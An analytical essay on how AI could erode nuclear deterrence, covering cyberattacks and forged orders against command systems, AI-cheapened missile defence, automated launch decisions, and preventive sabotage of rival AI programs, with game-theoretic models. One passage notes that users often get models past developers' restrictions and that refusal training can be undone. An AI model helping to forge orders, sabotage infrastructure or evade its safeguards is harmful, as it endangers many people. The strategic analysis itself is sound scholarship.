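Nobody outside the governments concerned can say how long a cyberattack would disable a nuclear command system, but past accidents give some indication. In October 2010 a hardware fault cut off a base in Wyoming from 50 nuclear missiles for less than an hour. The air force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to disable the main system and such backups at the same time.

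Militaries also keep many of their most important systems off the internet. This makes an attack harder but not impossible, because malicious software can arrive on a memory stick, a maintenance laptop or a new component. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably reached Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in this way, and it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. But it did so gradually, while Iranian engineers did not know the cause. An attack on a command system would have to work in the right few minutes, and the attacker might be unable to check whether its software was still on the isolated network.

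Pimpale thinks that AI could help an attacker more with hacking than with any other way of delaying a launch, because hacking is almost entirely software and intelligence work. He also considers it the hardest method to guarantee, and warns that an enemy that noticed an attempt might put its forces on alert. The defender can use AI to find and repair its own flaws, but a country that is behind in AI might miss flaws that the leader's AI could find. Older and simpler equipment may then be safer than the newest, because it has less software to attack.

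More alarmingly, an attacker could forge an order, such as one telling submarine crews to stand down. Most ciphers in everyday use are secure only if certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows that computer scientists can be wrong about how hard a problem is, although it did not itself break these ciphers.

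One-time codes do not depend on any such assumption. Suppose headquarters wants to send the digit 7 and shares a secret random digit, 5, with a submarine. It adds the two and sends only the last digit of the sum, 2. The crew subtracts 5, counting back from 0 to 9, and recovers the 7. An eavesdropper who sees the 2 learns nothing, because each possible message from 0 to 9 matches a different, equally likely secret digit. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved that this works for messages of any length, provided that the secret is random, is as long as the message and is never reused. A more powerful computer does not help the eavesdropper, because the intercepted digits do not contain the secret.

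The crew also needs proof that an order is genuine. A simple method is to give headquarters and the submarine sealed cards printed with the same random code. If the code has ten digits, a forger with one attempt has a one in ten billion chance of guessing it, however capable the forger's AI is.

People can still undermine a perfect code. In the 1940s Soviet officials printed some of their one-time keys twice, which let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages. A spy could also photograph the code cards. Even codes that nobody has copied protect only against false orders, and an attacker may only need to stop real orders from arriving, by jamming the radio or destroying the transmitter.

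### Building faster than a rival can respond

Pimpale argued in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026) that cheaper production could solve many of an attacker's problems at once. He lists six requirements for a disarming strike: the attacker must prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. In his view, none of this is physically impossible, and deterrence has lasted because doing all of it at the necessary scale would cost too much.

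He expects AI to be able to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. Designing rockets and satellites takes a lot of engineering, and defence contracts add paperwork and security rules. AI could do most of this work without any progress in robotics. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference covers research and testing costs, which manufacturers have to recover from a small number of sales.

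With costs this low, the leading country could afford large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to search for hidden weapons, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. It could also make warheads accurate enough to destroy silos with very small explosions. Pimpale thinks a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken one of the moral objections that American leaders raised in the 1950s. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could build what it needed in two to five years.

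The interceptor example shows how much depends on the size of the saving. The figures in the table are based on the CBO's price of $22 million per interceptor and the assumption that a fifth need replacing every year.

| Fall in cost | Cost of 100,000 interceptors | Yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.2 trillion | $440 billion |
| Threefold | $730 billion | $150 billion |
| Tenfold | $220 billion | $44 billion |

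The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence, so it could easily afford the system in the last row but would struggle to afford the one in the first. If interceptors of the CBO's design worked as planned, 100,000 of them would be enough to fire two at each of about 130 missiles launched together. That many interceptors would be too few to stop a full Russian attack, but probably plenty to stop what remained of one if many of the missiles had already been destroyed.

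Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching their products. If AI did all the research, administration and sales work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, manufacturing and launch costs would also have to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. Some of these costs would fall, since they include engineers' wages and parts whose prices reflect other companies' research. But metal, fuel, factories and technicians would still cost money.

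These companies are also fairly young and make few rockets. A factory making 100,000 interceptors would already spread its design costs over all of them, so automating the design would save less on each one.

Building and launching the interceptors would also take time. SpaceX began launching Starlink satellites in large numbers in 2019 and took about seven years to reach its present 10,500. A fleet of 100,000 interceptors would need 20,000 replacements a year, nearly twice the number of satellites now in Starlink. AI could help design better factories and rockets, but building those would take time before they could speed up production or launches.

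Testing is another limit. Novelly (2026) reports in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that America's next ground-based interceptor fell 18 months behind schedule because of problems with its motor. An AI might have diagnosed the fault sooner, but engineers would still have had to build and test-fire a new motor. Pimpale acknowledges in his longer essay that once AI is good enough, the speed of research will depend on how quickly people can run experiments.

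A lagging rival would see much of this build-up coming and have time to respond. Governments and even amateurs track satellites, and nobody could hide tens of thousands of new ones. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as a data centre, but he admits that a single spy could ruin the plan.

The laggard's responses could be much cheaper than the leader's weapons. Pimpale compares the two using the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out the other's spending. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which favours the attacker. He also describes a scenario in which the defence wins easily because interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold fall. The tenfold fall he predicts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the laggard could regain the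 advantage by adding a few decoys.

The lagging country's costs would probably fall too. Pimpale puts China about seven months behind the United States in AI. If AI cut hardware costs tenfold at a steady rate over eight years, a country seven months behind would pay only about 18 per cent more than the leader at any time, and a country two years behind would pay 78 per cent more. The leader would have a tenfold advantage only if its rival got no benefit from AI during those eight years.

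Pimpale recognises that his argument needs a large gap in AI capability. He thinks one could open up if AI speeds up its own development and companies stop losing secrets to each other. The argument is more worrying for Russia than for China, because he expects Russia to rely on freely available models several years behind the best.

### Safer retaliation, more accidents

A government that doubts its missiles would survive a first strike can adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing them as soon as it detects an attack. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so leaders could not undo a launch caused by a false alarm.

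False alarms of missile attack have happened. Around 1980, a caller woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at night to tell him that hundreds of missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a second call that it was a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

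If a country has one serious false alarm every five years, and each carries a 1 per cent chance that its leaders will launch, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 30 years is about 6 per cent. A country that could safely wait for the first explosion would avoid nearly all of this risk. American officials seem to have planned to wait. A 1981 directive told them not to rely on launching missiles on warning but to keep Soviet planners unsure whether they would, and in 1997 a White House official said the policy was to confirm an attack by detonations. China used to plan to absorb an attack before retaliating, but a Chinese military text now allows a launch before enemy warheads land.

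Launch on warning may also fail against missiles fired from nearby submarines. Lieber and Press, whose 2006 study Pimpale discusses, thought Russian leaders would take at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and respond. The warheads would arrive sooner than that. A government worried about this might give its leaders even less time to think, or let someone else decide.

Delegated launch authority allows officers to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach their leaders. It gives an enemy less reason to attack the capital, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake or without permission. The danger is greatest when communications fail for a reason other than an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, the officers of a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo could not ask Moscow whether a war had begun.

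The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leadership was destroyed. Accounts of how it worked differ, but in most of them, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the general staff, it passed launch authority to surviving officers and fired rockets that broadcast the launch order. A retired Soviet general said planners considered a fully automatic version but thought it too likely to cause an accidental war.

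Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership had been killed, may have made a launch on a false alarm less likely, because a leader who knows that someone will retaliate after his death has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. It also created the possibility of other accidents, such as a mistaken launch by the people given that authority. Delegating launch authority and launching on warning are partly substitutes, so a country that feels unsafe may have to choose which of these risks to accept.

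### When governments doubt they could retaliate

Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that AI makes this choice more dangerous. A government confident that it can retaliate can keep slow procedures that leave people in charge. One that expects to lose its missiles or leaders in the first few minutes has more reason to let software interpret warnings, or even launch weapons, and to accept a higher chance of error for speed.

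An unusual weakness of software that detects nuclear attacks is that its designers would have to train it mostly on simulations, because there are hardly any real attacks to learn from. An enemy or a third party might also be able to trick it.

The people supervising the software may not catch its mistakes. Horowitz describes experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than participants who had no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it had not pointed out and followed its wrong advice even when completely reliable instruments contradicted it. An officer in Petrov's position who had worked for years with an excellent warning system might find it hard to believe that the system was wrong.

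Horowitz expects this danger to be greatest when a technology is new and people trust it more than they should. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore correct warnings. With more experience, their trust should match how well the system works. A government that rushed to adopt AI because it feared a first strike would be using it when the danger of excessive trust was greatest.

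Militaries also have reasons to be careful. They test important systems thoroughly, and leaders do not like to give up control over nuclear weapons. Horowitz adds that good software could make accidents less likely by warning of an attack sooner, which would give leaders more time to check whether the warning was real.

Horowitz acknowledges that there is very little evidence yet that countries less sure of their ability to retaliate are more likely to automate their nuclear forces. The United States, which is confident in its submarines, decided to keep a crew on its new B-21 bomber, while Russia has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, and discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz thinks that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also find automation tempting. The Russian example supports him less than it seems to, because Russia's arsenal would be the hardest for the United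 States to destroy. He attributes Russia's interest to its weaker conventional forces, which make it depend more on nuclear weapons, but a country can depend on nuclear weapons and still be sure that it could retaliate.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz would like more countries to make this commitment, but he expects the countries least sure they could retaliate to be the least willing, because they have the most to gain from an automatic response.

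## Whether a rival would attack a leading AI program in a nuclear-armed state

A government that fears a rival's AI program will take away its ability to retaliate could attack that program. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree sharply over how likely this is. They put the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. Researchers at RAND consider a war of this kind unlikely.

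Premises 1 and 2 hold about as well here as before. A laggard that bombed American data centres would know that it had left the American missiles and submarines intact. Premise 3 is less certain, because nobody knows whether a government would use nuclear weapons in response to the loss of some data centres. Premise 6 changes most. A declining state can usually rely on its own arsenal after its rival overtakes it, but a laggard may expect its rival's superintelligence to find its submarines or build a working missile shield.

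The break-even risk then depends on how likely the laggard thinks this is and on how likely an attack is to prevent it. Suppose, as before, that a state with a working deterrent can keep half of what is in dispute, worth 5, and that a state at its rival's mercy can expect −44. If the laggard puts its chance of ending up at the leader's mercy at x, waiting is worth 5 − 49x. Attacking the leading program lowers the laggard's payoff by 2 and has a chance s of removing the danger for good. If the attack fails, the danger is unchanged. Before counting nuclear retaliation, attacking therefore raises the laggard's expected payoff by 49xs − 2. Retaliation would lower its payoff by 100, so the break-even risk of retaliation, in per cent, is also 49xs − 2.

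| Chance of ending up at the leader's mercy | Attack certain to work | Even chance of working | One in five chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never attacks | Never attacks | Never attacks |
| 10% | 2.9% | 0.5% | Never attacks |
| 50% | 22.5% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 47% | 22.5% | 7.8% |

A laggard that trusts its own arsenal has no reason to attack. A laggard certain that it will lose its arsenal would accept a 47 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation if the attack were sure to work, but less than 8 per cent if the attack had a one in five chance of working. Because the formula multiplies the laggard's fear of losing its arsenal by the chance that an attack would work, halving either one reduces the temptation to attack by the same amount.

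### Four variables and one belief

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Its framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

A preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that will leave it exposed to a hostile rival. A nuclear-armed state that was falling behind would probably not attack over a shift in wealth alone, since North Korea has stayed safe next to much richer enemies.

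The second variable is how effective the available forms of attack are, which corresponds roughly to s. The third is roughly the losses from attacking, which include the risk of retaliation, lost trade and any conventional war that might follow.

The fourth factor is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, because the rival will either start a war or demand too much. American superintelligence could threaten British submarines as easily as Chinese ones, but few people in London expect the United States to use it against them. A state's chance of ending up at the leading state's mercy is therefore the chance of losing its deterrent multiplied by the chance that the leading state would take advantage of the loss.

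Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly argue that states have an incentive to fight if they believe AGI would give a decisive strategic advantage. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI might become could make war more likely.

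There is some evidence that officials and experts give different advice if they believe the first state to develop AGI gains an advantage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government after an AGI had been developed. Those who held this belief wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. But a more aggressive response is not necessarily an attack, and participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice.

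### Attacks that a nuclear threat would not cover

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that nuclear weapons may strongly discourage a large attack on American AI infrastructure. Leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously, and crippling such an extensive system with missiles or bombs would take more than a few low-casualty strikes. He thinks much the same is true of China, despite its smaller arsenal. Below some level of violence, however, an attacker would run little or no risk of nuclear retaliation, though neither side can be sure in advance where that level is.

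An enemy could attack many targets in an AI program without reaching that level. Mueller lists chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who work on or invest in them. The methods include hacking, sabotage, assassination and threats. Some of these have little downside for the attacker, and he points out that a state then has little reason to refrain, even if the attack will probably fail. In the earlier illustration, if a covert attack had a downside of only 0.1 and carried no risk of retaliation, a laggard with a 10 per cent chance of ending up at the leader's mercy would find it worth trying with just over a 2 per cent chance of success.

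Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. No state could bomb American data centres anonymously, because few have the means and American sensors would detect the attack. But sabotage, such as a fire at an electricity substation or an error that ruined months of training, might look like an accident. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage, so a rival that wanted to avoid blame might only be able to slow the leader down.

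He doubts that simple ways of strengthening the threat would work. If the leader announced exactly which attacks it would punish, a rival could safely carry out anything slightly milder. Retaliating only against the attacker's own AI program might not deter a state that was already losing the race, since it could be happy to lose its program in exchange for destroying a more valuable one.

China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let American companies make the breakthroughs, then copy those breakthroughs and try to put them to use faster. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private laboratory had built. A government that planned to copy American work would want spies in American laboratories, and it would lose a source of information if it destroyed those laboratories.

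### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under this theory, if a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack power supplies or data centres. No state would try, because it would expect this response. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

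The theory, whose name recalls mutual assured destruction, requires sabotage severe enough to stop a superintelligence project but mild enough not to provoke nuclear retaliation. This could be possible if the laggard has more at stake than the leader. Suppose the leader would get 10 by keeping its lead and 5 by losing it, since its arsenal would still protect it, and that nuclear war is worth −100 to both sides. By Powell's formula, the leader would accept at most a 4.5 per cent risk of nuclear war to keep its lead. A laggard that was certain to end up at the leader's mercy would accept up to 47 per cent to prevent that. The laggard would therefore have far more reason to destroy the data centres than the leader would have to start a nuclear war over them.

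This difference depends on the laggard being nearly certain of the danger. If it thought the danger only 10 per cent likely, it would accept a risk of 4.7 per cent, about the same as the leader would.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

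In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics that deterrence can work without perfect intelligence or exact red lines. Their proposed trigger is the point at which AI takes over the work of improving AI. A state that is unsure how much its rivals will tolerate has a reason to be careful.

AI is taking over AI development gradually, which makes this shift less convincing as a trigger for an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages may already be visible in AI engineering's current reliance on coding agents. No state is known to have attacked a rival's laboratories in response. If a lagging state tolerates each small step, it may never see one that seems to justify a war.

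A rival would have fewer targets to hit if the leader trained its most advanced model at only a few sites. But a leader that expected sabotage could spread the training across more sites, and the rival would then need a large attack, which is the kind nuclear weapons deter best.

### The comparison with Cuba

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate a rival's program. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless.

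Their first reason is weaker than it used to be. They themselves quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes this may not expect a rival to disarm him, but he is unlikely to ignore AI altogether.

Despite these doubts, they think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The danger would be greatest if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

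The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis is better evidence that a rival would start a crisis than that it would attack, because Kennedy chose a blockade. Suppose a laggard thinks it has an even chance of ending up at the leader's mercy, so that waiting is worth −19.5. If a crisis had a 40 per cent chance of making the leader stop for good, the laggard would accept about a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war in that crisis. This is much higher than the 1.6 per cent in the earlier blockade example, but lower than the chance of war that Kennedy reportedly saw in 1962.

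A crisis over AI would also be harder to settle than the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States could check that the Soviet Union had removed its missiles from Cuba, but a rival that demanded an end to a training project would have trouble confirming that the leading state had not continued it elsewhere. The leading state would also have to give up its advantage in what might be its most important industry, a larger concession than the few dozen missiles Khrushchev withdrew.

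### A model in which deterrence fails

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not hold in a race to AGI. Tan uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before a rival does, and neither state in the model can attack the other.

The first state to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a benefit V, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

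**First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I**

**Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D**

A state prefers to deploy first if the first payoff is larger. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out. Each state therefore wants to deploy first once V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π], no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing. The states will race to deploy once V passes 12.5. If each would lose 1,000 in a disaster, deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because states deploy there even though they expect to lose by doing so. Doubling the loss from a disaster widens the region, because it raises the upper figure to 512.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

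In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike can expect to avoid nuclear war. The possible damage from such a war is therefore only a reason not to strike, and the greater that damage, the greater the benefit needed to justify a first strike.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy, so waiting offers no protection. If one state's restraint made the other more likely to hold back, D would no longer cancel. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon allows stable cooperation when the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of going first. He says their model describes the choice before the race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

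He also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing and has no second strike, which is the point in dispute. If nuclear weapons let the follower keep 40 per cent of the benefit, the states would not race until V reached 62.5, five times the original figure. If the follower kept half, neither state would deploy just to avoid coming second.

Tan shows that a loss falling only on the state that deploys would restore deterrence. He has in mind a large deposit that a developer would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system. A threat of attack could have a similar effect. If the follower again gets nothing, and deploying AGI carries a 10 per cent chance of an attack that would reduce the leader's payoff by 1,000, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 137.5.

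A state could avoid nuclear retaliation by waiting instead of launching a preventive attack, so the prospect of retaliation still counts against attacking. Tan's model therefore gives reason to worry about states deploying unsafe AI, but little reason to think nuclear weapons would fail to deter an attack on a data centre.

Root (2026) is more hopeful about the effect of shared dangers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models several versions of the race as games and finds that adding cumulative risks, such as AI misuse or misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

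### How much warning and how long a delay

A lagging state can act in time only if it learns early enough that the leader is close to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

Suppose a state that is behind in AI thinks its rival has a 5 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence this year. Its intelligence service would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if the rival were going to succeed, and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. After an alarm, the chance that the rival would succeed would be only about 30 per cent. If the state also thought there was an even chance that a superintelligent rival would disarm and exploit it, the overall chance of that happening would be about 15 per cent. An attack with an even chance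 of success would then not justify a 2 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation.

A rival that waited for better evidence might get it too late if AI were improving itself quickly. But even a superintelligence would need physical equipment to hunt submarines or shoot down missiles. If building that equipment took two to five years, as Pimpale estimates, the rival would have time to notice. It would have less warning of a cyberattack on its command system, because that would require little new equipment.

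The benefit of attacking also depends on how long the leader would take to recover. Suppose the leading program needs another year of work and its speed is proportional to the number of chips it has. An attack destroys half the chips, and the leader takes a year to replace them. Half the work is then left, which takes six months at full speed, so the attack has delayed the program by six months. If it had destroyed a tenth of the chips, the delay would have been about five weeks.

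Even the larger attack would not quite close the seven-month gap that Pimpale estimates between the United States and China. It would narrow the gap less if the United States replaced the lost chips with ones serving ordinary customers, or attacked Chinese data centres in return. The researchers would keep their knowledge, and copies of the models would probably survive elsewhere. A victim may also redouble its efforts, as Iraq did when it pursued a larger and more secret nuclear weapons program after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

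A six-month delay might still help a rival that needed time to protect its submarines or negotiate, but the rival could start doing both without attacking.

The leader can make an attack less tempting by making its program easier to repair. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. Spare capacity and backup power would cost money and might slow AI development a little, but they would not threaten China's nuclear forces. In the table, reducing an attack's chance of success from one half to one fifth cuts the break-even risk for a badly frightened laggard from 10 to 2.9 per cent.

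### Chip plants and data centres in other countries

The United States also depends on AI facilities in countries that have no nuclear weapons. An attacker might think that Washington would be much less willing to risk nuclear war over those facilities than over its own territory.

The day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in 2026, Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf with drones. Amazon's damaged sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline more than six months later, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Amazon told customers to move their data elsewhere and gave no date for completing repairs. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that some customer data is permanently lost. In July, Iran said it had also hit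 Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

These attacks are weak evidence about whether nuclear weapons deter a preventive strike. Iran was already at war and being bombed by the United States when it retaliated, so it had less to lose than a country at peace. And its aim was to hurt the United States and its partners in the Gulf, not to stop anyone from reaching superintelligence.

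The attacks are better evidence of how vulnerable data centres are. Drones put large facilities out of action for months, so it seems reasonable to assume that replacing lost chips would take a year, at least in a war zone. The danger may also have discouraged investment. OpenAI had planned to take a fifth of a huge new data-centre complex in the Emirates, but the same news story reports that it had still not signed a lease in September. The Emirates are considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

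Taiwan matters much more, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If its chip plants were destroyed, the leading AI program could at first keep running on the chips already in American data centres. But if the program's stock of chips had been doubling every year, a year without new ones would leave it with half as many as it had expected. China could cause this shortage without attacking American territory.

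If China destroyed Taiwan's chip plants in a military attack, it would badly damage the world economy, including its own, and lose one of the most valuable things on an island it wants to govern. It would also risk war with the United States, though the American government has long avoided saying whether it would fight for Taiwan. A cyberattack or sabotage at the plants would be less risky but would probably do less damage.

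AI could also make a war over Taiwan more likely without being its main cause. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Mueller expects that in such a war, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions. China could then attack American data centres, even if it would never have started a war just to destroy them.

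### A leader that attacks to stay ahead

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This is plausible because a state with AGI would know what the technology could do, while a state without it would have to guess. The leading state might also be able to use its AI for cyberattacks that its rival could neither stop nor trace.

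The leader, however, has less to fear from waiting. In the earlier figures, it gets 10 if it keeps its monopoly and 5 if it does not. If an attack lowers its payoff by 2 and has a chance s of preserving the monopoly, the break-even risk is 5s − 2 per cent. That is 3 per cent if the attack is certain to work, and the leader would not attack if the chance of success were below 40 per cent. A leader is therefore most likely to choose covert sabotage, unless it thinks its AI has already made its rival's nuclear weapons nearly harmless.

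The leading state would have a stronger motive to act against its rival if it thought the rival's AI was unsafe. In Tan's model, a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, which he calls the "saviour premium". Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and the leading state thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Going first then reduces its expected loss by 100 units. The state could use the same belief to justify sabotaging the rival's system, and might think it was protecting everyone, including the rival.

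The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which ended in 1949 without a preventive attack. A country leading in AI might be more confident about sabotaging a rival's data centres than American commanders were about defeating the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with during the monopoly, whereas China has hundreds now.

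## Whether the AI leader can promise to leave its rival's deterrent intact

A leader that fears an attack on its AI program could promise never to disarm its rival. If premise 6 holds, the rival can rely on its own arsenal and does not need the promise. If AI could disarm the rival, the rival's safety would depend on the leader keeping its promise, and the commitment problem would return.

The leader would have the least reason to keep its promise when it was furthest ahead. Suppose it would gain 5 by disarming its rival, but its allies, trading partners and voters could make it lose 6 for breaking its word. It would then keep the promise. If AI later made the leader so rich and strong that they could make it lose only 1, it would break the promise. The rival could not punish it either, having just lost the weapons it would need. Because the rival can foresee this, it may distrust the promise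 even while the leader still has good reason to keep it.

In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. They write that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja ignore the possibility of deliberately earning trust, and they examine how the United States could try to do so.

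### How much the laggard has to believe

In one of Patell and Guest's models, the leader has made a convincing promise, but there is a probability p that it will later change its mind. The laggard refrains from preventive war only if:

**p ≤ c / V**

Here c is what the laggard would lose by going to war, and V is what it would lose if the leader broke the promise and left it at the leader's mercy. In the previous section's figures, V is 49 and c is 2 plus 100 times the risk of nuclear retaliation. If that risk is 10 per cent, c is 12, and the laggard will tolerate up to about a 24 per cent chance of betrayal. If the leader had no nuclear weapons, c would be 2 and the limit would be about 4 per cent. A nuclear-armed leader can therefore keep the peace with a fairly unreliable promise.

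The promise may not have to last long, because the rival might expect to catch up. But the risk that the leader will break it grows with each change of government. If each new American president had a 10 per cent chance of wanting to disarm China, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one of the next three would want to.

A leader cannot prove its good intentions just by spending money. Suppose a leader would lose 2 in a war, and that dominating its rival would be worth 5 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would pay up to 2 to be believed and avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 7, because it would avoid the war and get to dominate its rival later. An aggressive leader would therefore make any payment that a restrained one would. Only a penalty for breaking the promise can help, and in this example it would have to be at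 least 5.

### Laws, officials and instructions for AI

Most of the steps that Patell and Guest think the United States could take soon would make breaking a promise more politically damaging. The president could appoint officials known for respecting other countries' sovereignty, though a later president could replace them. Congress could insist on being consulted before any attack, including a covert one. That requirement would need careful wording. A disarming strike by AI-controlled weapons might take an hour and involve no soldiers, so it could fall outside a rule like the one in a 2014 war powers bill, which covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

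Developers could also write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their AI to behave, and train their models to refuse to help disarm another country. But users often get models to do things that developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of the model can easily undo the training. The laggard would have to believe that the models it knew about would refuse and that the leader had no secret models. Even a model that refused to help hunt submarines might design a better magnetic sensor for geologists, which a navy could then use.

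Some of these signals could backfire. If the United States announced new rules for secret weapons designed by AI, China might conclude that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest do not expect any single measure to be enough, but they think several together might reassure a rival that was unsure whether it was in danger. They are much less hopeful about reassuring a rival that was certain the United States both could and wanted to disarm it.

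### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

A leader could deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit it for breaking the promise. Money would work badly, because a deposit worth 10 per cent of the leader's economy would shrink to 1 per cent if AI made that economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips instead. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked its rival, but it would have to act before American forces seized them. Chips abroad may also be easier for others to attack, as Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf suggest.

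Another proposal is to build weapons that work only in defence. A missile could, for example, have a lock that disables it when it enters a rival's airspace. The rival would need to check that nobody had removed the lock and that the leader had no large stock of unlocked weapons. A nuclear missile with this lock could not be used to retaliate either, so the leader would probably accept the lock only on other weapons, such as drones.

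The leader could also install a switch that cut power to its military data centres if sensors detected that it had launched a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a loose diplomatic precedent, since a complaint that one party had seriously broken the deal would automatically bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But the switch would carry a risk that the Iran deal did not, because an enemy that fooled it might shut down a great power's defences. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

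### Limits on interceptors, sensors and AI itself

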